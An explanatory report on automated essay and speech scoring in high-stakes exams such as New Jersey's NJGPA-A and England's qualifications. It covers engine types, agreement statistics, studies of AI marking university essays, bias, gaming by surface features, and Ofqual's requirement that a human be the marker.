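# Human Oversight of Automated Scoring in High-Stakes Tests, and Test-Takers' Rights to Explanation and Revision

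## How do machines score essays and spoken answers?

Automated scoring is the use of software, called a scoring engine, to score written or spoken test answers. The engine takes the text of an essay or the recording of a spoken answer and produces a numerical score. On some tests, a person also scores every answer. On others, the engine's score is used directly in the result for most test-takers, and people review only a selection of the answers.

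A high-stakes test is one whose result decides something important for the person who takes it, such as graduation, admission, a visa or a licence. In New Jersey, for example, state law requires a test of reading, writing and computation for all eleventh-graders and makes set levels of proficiency a minimum requirement for graduation, as the New Jersey State Board of Education (2026) noted when it adopted the passing score for the newest version. For students who fall short, the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJGPA-A Standard Setting Summary and Cut Scores* (2026) lists a retest, alternative tests and an appeal with a portfolio of work. All of these take up time in the last year of school.

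Experts exercise all the judgement that a multiple-choice question needs before the test, when they write the question and fix the right option. Any person or machine that can read the test-taker's choice can then score it. A constructed response, meaning an answer that the test-taker writes or speaks, can require much of that judgement during scoring instead. How much depends on the question, according to Williamson in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, published in January 2026. If the right answer is the single word "oxygen", examiners can decide in advance which misspellings to accept and whether to accept the chemical symbol, and a simple rule can then score every answer. No such rule exists for an essay, so the scorer has to weigh its meaning, structure, accuracy and logic against written descriptions of quality, and two competent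 scorers may give different scores that are both defensible.

### One essay, from submission to result

In spring 2026, the writing part of New Jersey's graduation test, the NJGPA-A, was a single task. Students had to either explain a topic or write an argument that drew on texts with differing views. Essays earn points under a rubric, the written criteria for scoring (called a mark scheme in England). The New Jersey Department of Education's *Writing Rubrics for the NJSLA-A and the NJGPA-A* has separate rubrics for composition (ideas and focus, organization, and word choice) and conventions (grammar, punctuation and spelling).

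The descriptions of adjacent score points differ largely in their adverbs. In the rubric for explanatory essays in grades 4 and 5, an essay gets a 4 if it "clearly" conveys ideas about its topic, a 3 if it "generally" does so and a 2 if it "somewhat" does. The department tells scorers to find the "best fit" rather than use the rubric as a checklist, so an essay can get a 3 without matching every line of the description for that score.

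People learn to apply such wording from examples. New Meridian (2025) describes how, for the state's previous test, educators met to read real student answers and agree on a score for each. The testing company Pearson built training sets from those answers, with notes explaining every score. The main reference was an "anchor set" of clear examples at each score point. Scorers had to show they could score correctly before they scored live answers. An engine usually learns from the same kind of material. For the new test, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, planned to train its engine on the scores people gave to practice answers from the previous autumn, according to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*.

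When two scorers rate the same essay, the testing body needs a rule for combining their scores. From around 2016, New Jersey gave each piece of writing one human and one machine score, and had a second person score it if the two were far apart. By 2025, a machine alone scored about 90 percent of the state's essays. Other programmes average or add the two scores, or use the human score as an input to the machine's scoring formula.

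The writing and reading parts combine into one English score on a scale from 300 to 650. The student's result depends on whether that score reaches the cut score, the number that separates one result from the next (in England, a grade boundary). *2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Standard Setting* (Schiff and Boczany, 2026) describes how the state sets it. Staff order the test questions from easiest to hardest, using data from students who have just taken the test. Panels of educators compare the questions with written descriptions of what a graduation-ready student can do, first alone and then in discussion, and converge on a recommended cut score. Thirty educators did this over three rounds for the English and mathematics tests. The State Board adopted 450 for both subjects on August 5, 2026, four months after students took the test, and reports went out on August 17. In English, 75.1 percent of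 students were classed as "Graduation Ready".

A cut score turns small differences in scoring into large differences in outcome. Scores of 449 and 450 reflect nearly the same performance but lead to opposite results. According to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an additional human scorer reviews the essay if the student is within two points of the cut and the essay received the lowest possible score on both rubrics. This safeguard is narrow, because a student at 449 whose essay scored slightly above the minimum gets no automatic extra reading.

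### Four kinds of engine

Every engine works on numbers, so the answer must first become digital text. A typed essay is already digital text, but software must read a handwritten one. Williamson warns that recognition tools built on language models may replace the student's word with a more common one, or silently correct an error that the test was meant to catch. A speech recogniser transcribes spoken answers, and the engine can then measure both the words in the transcript and features of the sound, such as speed, pauses and pronunciation. Transcription errors carry over into the score. After this stage, engines use the same basic methods to score writing and speech.

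The oldest of them combines hand-designed features with a regression. A feature is something that a program can count or calculate, such as the number of words, the rate of grammatical errors or the rarity of the vocabulary. Developers choose the features, compute them for a large set of essays that people have already scored, and let a statistical procedure find the weights that bring the predicted scores closest to the human ones. An invented engine for a scale of 1 to 4 might end up with this formula:

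score = 0.6 + 0.004 × words + 0.5 × vocabulary level − 0.1 × errors per 100 words

An essay of 400 words with a vocabulary level of 3 and five errors per 100 words gets 0.6 + 1.6 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.2, which rounds to 3. Anyone with the formula can see that length contributed 1.6 points. Real engines may use far more features (Williamson gives 1,500 as an example), but the principle goes back to Ellis Page. His 1966 program used 32 features to score 276 high school essays, and its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the average human score (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020, *Automated Evaluation of Writing*).

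Developers can train a neural network on human-scored answers without choosing which features it should measure. The network consists of layers of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network receives an essay and produces a score, and an algorithm compares that score with the human one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions over many essays, the developers fix the parameters and the engine is ready to use. It scores essays using patterns that the algorithm found, which may correspond to organization or clarity, or to nothing a person would recognize.

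The third kind of engine starts from a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict words from their context. Some models predict the next word, while others, such as Google's BERT, fill in words that have been blanked out. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on human-scored essays until it can sort new essays into score points. The general training has already given the model a representation of English, so the engine does not have to learn the language from a few thousand exam answers.

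The fourth kind uses a general model such as GPT-4, with no training for the particular test. The testing body gives the model a prompt containing the rubric, the essay and perhaps a few scored examples, and the model generates a score. One system can serve every question. This is a strong attraction in England, where examiners write new papers for each session and almost never try the questions out first, so there are no scored answers to train on. But expert judgement enters only through the prompt. Williamson points out that telling a model to apply a mark scheme does not build the mark scheme into the model.

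Williamson compares the four on several properties, three of which matter most to someone who wants to check or contest a score.

| Engine | Can an expert read how the score arose? | Does the same essay always get the same score? | What did it learn from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features with a regression | Yes | Yes | Human-scored answers, fully known to the builders |
| Neural network trained on human-scored answers | No | Yes | Human-scored answers, fully known to the builders |
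| Fine-tuned language model | No | Not necessarily | Known human-scored answers, on top of general text that the builders cannot fully specify |
| General model with the rubric in a prompt | No | Not necessarily | General text that the builders of the scoring system neither control nor can fully specify |

As the third column shows, a generative model may give the same essay different scores on different occasions. These models often pick their next word partly at random, and researchers have seen the same prompt produce different outputs even when the setting that governs this randomness, the "temperature", is zero. Providers also update their models, sometimes without announcing it, so an essay scored in May and again in August may be scored by two different versions.

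The last column is relevant to bias because engines that learn from human scores can pick up the scorers' prejudices. A general model given a prompt avoids that source of bias, though it may bring others from its general training text.

Even the "Yes" for the regression needs qualifying. An expert can follow a sum with 1,500 terms, but a student would get little from seeing it. Developers also build hybrids, such as a simple regression whose inputs are numbers that a language model extracted from the essay. Williamson counts the regression step in such a hybrid as fully interpretable. Casabianca and colleagues, whose 2024 classification Williamson reproduces, put models of this type among the less transparent ones because people cannot readily interpret the inputs. Their view seems more useful for a test-taker, since the weight on an input explains little if nobody can say what the input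 measures.

### Measuring agreement

Testing bodies usually judge an engine by comparing its scores with human scores on the same answers. In this invented table, a person and an engine have each scored the same 100 essays from 1 to 4. The rows show the person's score and the columns show the engine's.

| | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 3 | Engine 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 1** | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
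| **Human 2** | 3 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| **Human 3** | 1 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 40 |
| **Human 4** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays to which both give the same score. These essays lie on the diagonal and total 6 + 28 + 27 + 7 = 68, or 68 percent. Adjacent agreement is the share whose two scores differ by one point, here 30 percent. Reports often add the two measures, which gives 98 percent.

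The trouble with that figure is how much of it comes free. Most essays in the table get a 2 or a 3, so two scorers who handed out scores at random, in the same proportions, would still be within a point of each other 82 percent of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this, and it also penalises a large difference more than a small one. Its formula is

κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ] / [Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ]

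Here i is the human score and j the engine's, and Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays observed in that cell of the table. Eᵢⱼ is the number that chance would put there: the row total times the column total, divided by the number of essays. Both sums run over all the cells. (Many versions also divide each squared difference by a constant, which cancels out.)

In the table, 30 essays differ by one point and 2 by two points, so the upper sum is 30 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 38. By chance, one would expect 48 essays to differ by one point, 16 by two and 2 by three, so the lower sum is 48 × 1 + 16 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 130. Kappa is therefore 1 − 38/130, or about 0.71. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

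An engine that gave all 100 essays a 2, regardless of content, would be within a point of the human scorer on 90 of them, but its kappa would be 0.

No single value of kappa makes an engine good enough for every use. Williamson reports that ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, advises testing bodies in its best-practice guide to set and justify a threshold for each use. An average over all essays also cannot identify the two students whose scores were two points apart.

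### Why agreement is not enough

Inferring from a high kappa that the engine measures writing ability requires assuming that the engine bases its scores on the qualities the rubric describes and that the human scores measure those qualities.

The invented formula above shows how the first can fail. Among ordinary students, longer essays tend to be better, so an engine that relies heavily on length may agree well with human scorers. But if the student with the 400-word essay pastes in all the paragraphs a second time, the word count doubles while the error rate and vocabulary level stay the same. The predicted score rises from 3.2 to 4.8, which is above the top of the scale, so the essay earns full marks even though it has become worse. The agreement study would not have revealed this problem unless the sample contained padded essays. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, who worked at ETS, list repeated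 paragraphs among the tricks students actually use, along with showy synonyms and stock phrases that frame an argument without adding to it. Developers respond with filters that flag suspicious answers, but they cannot anticipate every trick.

Developers of a feature-based engine can at least see the problem and remove word count, though this would probably reduce agreement. With a neural network, they have to investigate which patterns matter, and the tools for this can mislead. An experiment outside testing, cited by Williamson, illustrates the danger that good results on familiar cases may not reveal how a model produced them. Vafa and colleagues found that an AI model could give successful routes through New York without having built a valid map of the streets, and its performance dropped sharply when they introduced detours.

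The second premise concerns human scorers. In a 1961 study described by Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers from several professions to sort student essays by merit, using their usual standards. The readers fell into five groups, which prioritised ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. Rubrics and scorer training exist largely to narrow such differences. But an engine trained on human scores learns to weigh these qualities as the scorers did, faults included, and the case for the validity of its scores can often be no stronger than the evidence that the human scores are valid.

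The evidence a testing body needs depends on what it claims for its scoring engine. It might claim that the engine predicts the score a person would have given, replicates how people score, complements them by being better at some aspects of writing and worse at others, or improves on them. Williamson concludes that agreement with human scores alone supports only the claim of prediction. The other claims also require a match between the engine's features and the rubric, a relation between its scores and other measures of the same students' writing, stable results across different tasks, and separate checks for different groups of test-takers.

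None of this shows that machine scores are bad. Bennett and Zhang, in a 2015 analysis that Williamson draws on, accept that machine and human scores could be interchangeable if the case for the human scores were complete and the engine matched them almost perfectly. They doubt that the case for the human scores is complete for any real test, which is as much a criticism of human scoring as of engines.

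### Who uses scoring engines in 2026

American states are among the largest users of automated scoring. Before the spring 2026 tests, New Jersey officials planned to have Cambium's engine score most of the writing in grades 3 to 10 and on the graduation test. People were to score the answers it flagged as unusual or borderline, and the company assumed they would score 25 percent of the writing. Officials said the engine was not generative AI, which rules out a general model with a prompt but not the other three kinds. Scoring may not have followed this plan. In July, Schiff and Boczany listed "extensive hand scoring" of the writing and the work of setting new cut scores as reasons for the late results. The department's FAQ, updated in September 2026, explains the rubrics and the extra reading near the cut score but does not mention an engine for writing.

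New Hampshire has worked with the same company. *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024) reported that an engine normally scored most essays there, with 15 to 25 percent going to people, and that the state was returning to human scorers for that year. Texas uses a hybrid design that sends answers to people when the engine's confidence is low (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, 2024). Massachusetts also uses an engine on its state test.

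Tests of English for study and migration adopted automated scoring early but used it in different ways. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report that in 2020 Pearson's engine was the sole scorer of essays in the Pearson Test of English (PTE), while ETS used a machine score alongside a human one for TOEFL and for the GRE, a test for graduate school. In 2026, Williamson describes automated essay scoring as well established in TOEFL and the GRE. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani also list the GMAT, for business schools, and licensing tests for accountants and teachers among the tests that use the technology. England's school-leaving examinations are not in this group, because Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the only marker.

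## How do machine scores compare with human ones?

Human examiners remain in charge of marking England's school-leaving exams, and Ofqual has measured how consistently they mark. Its figures are a useful benchmark for scoring engines because trained examiners disagree considerably in essay subjects.

### How consistent are human examiners?

Exam boards in England check their examiners during marking. Senior examiners pick some real answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. Software then adds these answers, called seeds, to the examiners' queues, where they typically make up about 5 percent of the work. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds. *Marking consistency metrics*, a study by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira that Ofqual published in 2018, estimates how often candidates get the grade that the definitive marks would give them. It uses about 16.4 million marks from the summer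 2017 exams, nearly all of them on seeds.

An invented example shows how the estimate works. Suppose examiners' marks on a paper are right on average but vary around the definitive mark with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance) of 4 marks, and each grade is 10 marks wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, a candidate in the middle of a grade gets the definitive grade 79 percent of the time, while a candidate one mark above a grade boundary gets it 59 percent of the time. Adding a second paper of the same kind makes each grade 20 marks wide, but the standard deviation grows only to √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, because errors on the two papers partly cancel. The candidate in the middle then gets the definitive grade 92 percent of the time.

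For whole qualifications, the actual probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one that combined English language and literature. In every qualification, candidates had a better than 95 percent chance of being within one grade of the definitive grade. The probabilities were lower for single papers. Schools Week reported that just over half of English literature papers received the definitive grade, compared with about 62 percent of history papers and more than 85 percent of physics papers. All these figures compare an ordinary examiner with a senior one. Two ordinary examiners would probably agree less often, since both make errors.

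HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, an article from a higher education think tank, drew from this study the much-quoted estimate that about one grade in four is wrong. "Wrong" is a strong word, because the boards record a single definitive mark for each seed even where examiners could defend another. Rhead and colleagues point out that the probability of a correct grade would rise if other legitimate marks counted as correct. This caveat matters for judging examiners, but it matters less to a candidate who needed a B and got a C, because a different examiner would still have changed the outcome.

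Agreement between human scorers on single answers allows a more direct comparison with scoring engines. In the international studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, scorers gave the same mark to 46 to 75 percent of six-mark answers and came within one mark of each other on 87 to 98 percent. Examiners in England had broadly similar rates of agreement, with geography near the bottom of the range, and their consistency barely changed between 2013 and 2017.

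The figures are old, and Sherwood notes that Ofqual has published grade reliability by subject only once. More recent data cover only challenged papers. In summer 2025, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*, reviewers found a marking error in 198,880 of the 513,045 papers and other exam components they checked, or 38.8 percent. Schools tend to challenge marks that look wrong, so the rate across all papers is presumably lower.

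### General models on university essays

In 2026, a Cambridge-led team of psychologists and AI specialists tested general models on student essays for OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*. Psychology students at three British universities, 125 in all, volunteered 761 essays that examiners had marked between 2022 and 2025. The team had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same essays from 0 to 100. None of the models had training on scored psychology essays.

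The team varied the prompt in three ways:

- **The rubric.** The model got no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **The spread of marks.** The model got no information about it, the expected distribution, or the distribution with an instruction to correct for bias.
- **The method.** The model gave a mark directly, judged each part of the rubric before combining them, or chose a degree band first and then a mark within it.

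There were 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible prompts. The team chose the best one for each model on 153 of the essays, then used it on all 761. It also combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the models that were more accurate on the 153. Because the 761 essays include those 153, the results may slightly overstate the models' accuracy.

| University | Essays | Same degree band as the examiners | Average difference in marks | Quadratic weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
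|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The degree bands are First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third and Fail. The rank correlation measures how similarly the examiners and the models ordered the essays, with 1 meaning the same order. At Cambridge, the kappa was close to what OpRaise would expect between two human markers. The band agreement there also looks reasonable compared with Ofqual's figures for single papers in history and English literature, although the grading scales differ. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models put nearly two-thirds of the essays in a different band from the examiners.

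The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the team suspects the spread of grades explains the gap. Grades varied least at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in invigilated exams, and most at Manchester Metropolitan, where all were coursework. This can only be part of the explanation, because a narrow spread makes it easier to hit the right band with middling marks but normally lowers the rank correlation, and Cambridge had the highest rank correlation. Something about coursework, or how examiners mark it, may also have made the models' task harder. Whatever the cause, a university cannot assume that it will get the same level of agreement as another institution.

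All three models marked closer to the middle than the examiners did. On average, each gave several points less to an essay that examiners had marked 75, and several points more to one they had marked 50. A few points can turn a low First into an Upper Second. The spread of the models' marks was 47 to 82 percent of that of the examiners' marks, depending on the model and the university. Combining the models did not help, because all three had the same tendency.

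Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the same pattern in another subject. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria. In one condition, the models got only the rubric and the essay. In another, they got the same material, but all the essays went through a single chat. In the other two, they also got human marks, either alone or with the examiners' feedback.

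The models' mean marks seemed tolerably close to the examiners' mean of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 points below it to 7.3 above, with the largest excess in the single-chat condition. The differences were much larger for individual essays, where the models' overall marks ranged from 24 points too low to 21 too high. Giving the models human marks and feedback helped only modestly and inconsistently.

The team also fitted a model to predict the machine's mark from the examiner's. For two essays at opposite ends of the class, which the examiner had marked 50 and 80, the model predicts machine marks of about 66 and 67.

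Some of this flattening would appear even with a perfect machine. A single examiner's marks contain some luck, and essays that got 80 will include more lucky ones than unlucky ones, so a perfect second scorer would on average give them lower marks. For the same reason, it would on average give the lowest-scoring essays higher marks. Kay and colleagues had only one examiner's mark for each essay and acknowledge that a consensus of several would be a better standard. But luck could produce a line this flat only if the examiners' marks were almost entirely noise, and nothing in the research on human marking suggests that they are.

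Neither study settles what the best current models can do. OpRaise limits its claims to the model versions it tested, which newer models have since replaced. It also covered only one subject, and its volunteers may not be typical students. Kay and colleagues tested only one company's product, so the title of their Cardiff University paper, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), is broader than the evidence supports. They did find that using a newer model didn't fix the problems by itself. In the single-chat condition, GPT-5.1 Instant bunched its marks slightly more than GPT-4o did and was less consistent when it scored the same essays again.

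### Engines trained for one test

Results for purpose-trained engines look much better, but they mostly come from a different task. Williamson notes that research on automated essay scoring has concentrated on texts of about 300 words, scored more for writing quality than for content, often in tests of English as an additional language. Good results on those texts don't show that an engine can judge an argument about psychology.

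LanguageCert, which runs an English test for university entry, published a study of its own scoring engine in December 2025. The test has two writing tasks, a description of a graph or table and an essay of about 250 words. The engine uses regression to predict the score on each of four criteria from features such as sentence length and vocabulary diversity, along with numerical representations of the text from a fine-tuned BERT model. The study, *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025), compared the engine's scores with the final human scores of 2,394 test-takers.

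The rank correlation between the engine's total scores and the human ones was 0.87 on both tasks. The weakest correlation among the four criteria was about 0.75, for organisation and coherence. LanguageCert sends a script to a chief examiner when two scores differ by more than a set amount. This normally happens to about 10 percent of scripts with two human scores, but the engine's score differed from the final human score by more than that amount on only about 1.5 percent.

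These percentages come from different comparisons, as Coniam and colleagues acknowledge. The 10 percent compares two individual examiners. The 1.5 percent compares the engine with an average of two examiners' scores, which a chief examiner has corrected in disputed cases. Averaging removes part of the examiners' error. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an engine as error-prone as one examiner would cross the threshold on about 6 percent of scripts when compared with a two-examiner average. The engine's 1.5 percent is well below that, so the easier comparison probably does not explain its whole advantage.

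Another possible explanation is that the engine's training data included some of the answers used to evaluate it. Developers trained it on 2,232 scripts, the evaluation used 4,783, and Coniam and colleagues do not say whether the two sets overlapped. Good results on training scripts would be weak evidence of how well the engine scores new ones. The company also sells the test. It describes the study as the first of three phases, with a comparison against several independent examiners to follow. That comparison would be a fairer test of whether the engine matches people.

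This engine also narrows the spread of scores, though less than the general models did. On a scale that ends at 32, its highest score was 28, while human scores reached the maximum. Its standard deviation on the graph task was 5.37, against 6.24 for the human scores. Regression should produce roughly this narrowing, because its predictions lie closer to the average when an essay's quality is uncertain. In theory, the spread shrinks in proportion to the correlation with human scores, and here 0.87 × 6.24 gives 5.43, close to the observed 5.37. A testing body could widen the spread again with a simple formula. This would help where the engine ranks essays nearly correctly, but would do little at Manchester Metropolitan, where the ranking was poor.

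*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) tested both kinds of engine on the same essays, which helps separate the effect of the engine from that of the task. It used a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. An engine trained on hand-designed features had a higher kappa than GPT-4o-mini on all 15 essay questions. Its values ranged from 0.39 to 0.79, compared with 0.25 to 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini, including runs in which that model was given scored examples. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date. Still, the result shows why a testing body with thousands of scored answers to the same question might prefer to train an engine on them.

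All these comparisons treat the human score as correct. But No More Marking, a British company whose judges compare pairs of scripts and pick the better one, says the largest disagreements between its AI and human judges came from human error. This is plausible, given how often examiners disagree. However, the company sells the service, and its claim would be stronger if outside examiners had judged the disputed pairs without knowing which decision was the AI's. Even then, reliable judges can measure the wrong thing, as the company's own Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026).

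### Errors that fall on one group

An engine can be accurate on average and still be unfair to some test-takers. Suppose it scores 900 native speakers 0.05 points too high each and 100 learners of English 0.45 points too low each. These errors cancel, so the average error is zero. Ofqual (2026) warns that the performance of AI systems has varied between demographic groups in empirical studies.

Plasencia-Calaña looked for such differences with a measure called equalized odds. For each score, it compares two groups of students by how often the engine gives that score to essays that deserve it and to essays that do not. A value of 0 means these rates are the same for both groups. For English learners, the gap reached 0.40 on some questions. Gaps by gender were usually smaller. Both the trained engine and the general model showed differences, so avoiding human-scored training data did not remove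 the problem.

One question, on seeking multiple opinions, gave extreme results. The trained engine's gap between white students and others reached 0.91 for essays with a score of 5, while GPT-4o-mini's largest gap on that comparison was 0.28. The human scores for this question were already closely related to students' demographics. A program given only the students' backgrounds, without their essays, could predict those scores with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.57 or less on every other question. The trained engine was trained on those scores, which probably explains its much larger gaps.

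Plasencia-Calaña interprets the link between background and score as a sign of bias in the human scoring. The link could also reflect unequal schooling that produced real differences in the writing, and the scores alone cannot separate the two explanations. Equalized odds cannot separate them either, because it treats the human score as correct. An engine that perfectly copied examiners who underrate learners of English would have an equalized-odds gap of zero.

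OpRaise did not measure differences between groups, but its findings about language give a reason to expect them. The models gave higher marks for a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which people writing in a second language may find harder to produce even when their argument is sound. LanguageCert, whose test-takers sit its exams to prove their English, has left fairness between groups to the last phase of its programme.

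### Rewards for surface features

OpRaise measured four kinds of surface feature in each essay: length, vocabulary range, sentence complexity, and signs of connection between ideas, such as linking words. All four had small but statistically significant relationships with the models' marks, and broadly negligible ones with the examiners' marks. Vocabulary mattered most, especially for Gemini and Claude. The models cannot have learned to reward vocabulary from these examiners, who barely rewarded it and whose marks the models had not trained on. The tendency must have come from the models' general training or from how they responded to the prompt.

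The study did not test whether rewriting an essay would raise its mark, so these correlations do not prove that a student could game the models, though they do suggest what a student would try. Williamson cites studies in which changes as small as replacing a word with a synonym affected AI models' performance on assessment and reasoning tasks.

With a trained engine built on hand-designed features, the opportunities are easier to identify. When Plasencia-Calaña examined what drove the trained engine's scores on a question about mobile phones in school, readability formulas were among the most influential inputs. One was the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

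index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A passage of 100 words in ten sentences, with five long words, has a Gunning fog index of 0.4 × (10 + 5) = 6. Joining the sentences in pairs raises the index to 0.4 × (20 + 5) = 10. The text now appears four school years harder, though its ideas haven't changed. Whether this raises the essay's score depends on how the scoring engine weighs the index, but a coaching company with access to enough scored essays could find out.

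LanguageCert's developers screened out some crude cases before training, including scripts with very high repetition, few valid English words or fewer than 85 different words. An essay with a memorised structure and an inflated vocabulary would pass all three checks. The engine may be harder to fool than a formula, because its BERT part usually carries more weight than the hand-designed features. The published agreement figures don't show whether it is, because they come from test-takers who were writing for human examiners, not a machine.

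Padding and showy words can mislead human examiners too. But an examiner who notices the tenth copy of a memorised introduction can become suspicious, while a fixed engine will keep rewarding it.

### One error, many scripts

Human errors vary with the examiner. If ten examiners share 2,000 essays with the same unusual structure, and one of them marks that structure too harshly, about 200 students get lower scores than they should. A single engine that makes the same mistake underscores all 2,000, even though both systems might have the same error rate across the whole test.

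Repeated error also builds up within one student's result. Rhead and colleagues could add up the errors on separate questions as if they were independent because the boards usually send a candidate's answers to different examiners. The general formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a total has a second part:

variance of the total error = sum of the variances for each question + sum of the covariances between questions

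The covariances measure how far errors on different questions go in the same direction. With independent examiners they are about zero. If a paper has ten questions, and the error on each has a standard deviation of 1 mark, independent examiners produce a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 marks, on the whole paper. Suppose one engine scores all ten answers with the same accuracy on each question, but its errors for the same student have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because it always underrates that student's plain style. The 90 ordered pairs of questions then add 90 × 0.5 = 45 to the variance, which brings the total to 55 and the standard deviation to 7.4 marks. An engine can therefore be as accurate as a human examiner on each question and still be less accurate than independent examiners on the whole paper. The same would be true of one person who marked all ten answers, which is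 a good reason to divide them among several examiners.

OpRaise's results show how hard it is to get independent marks from machines. When the team had the models mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Claude and Gemini gave identical marks at least 98 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84 percent of the time. Asking the same model again will therefore usually reproduce the same mistake. Models from different companies also differed less than two people might. Every pair had a kappa above 0.74, far higher than the agreement between the combined models and the examiners at any of the universities. Models that agree may still be right, but these shared a tendency towards middling marks and a sensitivity to language, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a mark is right.

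Human systems can repeat errors too. A senior examiner who misjudges a seed sets the wrong standard for everyone who marks it, and a flaw in the mark scheme affects the whole cohort. Repeated errors are easier to correct once somebody notices them, because a testing body can find every script that meets the same conditions and score them all again. Scattered mistakes by individual examiners leave no such pattern to search for. But until somebody notices a repeated error, it can affect many students, as one did in Massachusetts in 2025.

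## Why should a person take part in the decision?

People are more likely to notice a repeated error if they still read the answers. In England they have to read them, because exam boards may not leave a student's mark to a scoring engine alone, however accurate it is. People who defend human involvement also give reasons that would still apply if the engine were more accurate, including responsibility, the meaning of a mark, what candidates expect and the need for a supply of experts.

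### England's rule

In September 2023, Ofqual told all awarding organisations (the exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) that using AI as the sole marker of students' work broke existing rules. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes the deciding definition of an assessor: "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Software is not a person, so it cannot be the assessor. Because the definition also covers reviews, a board could not comply by having a second engine check the first. Gateway applied the rule even to work that colleges mark themselves.

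Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons for its position in a policy paper the following April. The first was the existing requirement for human judgement. The second was precaution, because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year. Evidence could in principle overcome the second reason, but only a change of rules could remove the requirement. The policy does not restrict ordinary computer marking, in which human experts set the marking tables and the software cannot depart from them, because Ofqual does not count this as AI. A multiple-choice scorer clearly fits this description, but a regression engine is harder to classify because its weights are fixed but come from data rather than from an expert.

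In January 2026, Ofqual published Williamson's working paper and a blog post, *Using AI in marking* (2026). In the post, Ofqual described AI as promising for checking human marking and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Williamson is more measured, accepting that there are principled arguments for machine marks in high-stakes exams, given the right conditions and safeguards, but finding no general case for them in the current evidence. The paper calls for evidence specific to each qualification, its candidates and its question types.

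The working paper also leaves it unclear how far the rule reaches. Ofqual ruled out AI as the *sole* marker in its letter and policy, but in one passage Williamson writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. Suppose an engine marks every script and examiners re-mark a tenth of them. The engine is then the primary marker of all the scripts and the sole marker of nine-tenths of them. Williamson says a key question for regulation is how far such arrangements count as meaningful human oversight.

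Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy on July 16, 2026. The earlier description on the government's website began with the arrival of generative AI in 2023 and the new risks to coursework. The new description adds that AI, used responsibly, can improve efficiency and productivity and promote growth. Ofqual now aims to "enable safe AI driven innovation and growth", keep its regulation proportionate and continue to manage risks. The business secretary has joined the education and science secretaries in requesting the paper. Ofqual kept its five objectives of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. It also stated that "our regulatory approach remains the same" in a notice that BATOD, a British association of teachers of deaf children, reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

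So the emphasis moved towards growth, but the approach to regulation did not change. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* supports that reading. RM sells exam-marking software and is adding AI marking to it, so it would have had good reason to announce a relaxation of the rules. It welcomed the update but observed that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

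### Catching what the engine misses

The most familiar argument for human involvement is that a person can notice mistakes that the engine cannot. Examiners take shortcuts and vary in skill, but as Williamson points out, even a weak examiner can understand the sentences in a script. Engines can fail in ways no examiner would. Johnson and Zhang, whom Williamson cites, warn that a generative model may return a punctuation mark instead of a score. Lottridge and colleagues found that engines built on BERT were easier to fool than older, feature-based ones. The BERT engines gave undeservedly high scores to essays with shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense written in complex language.

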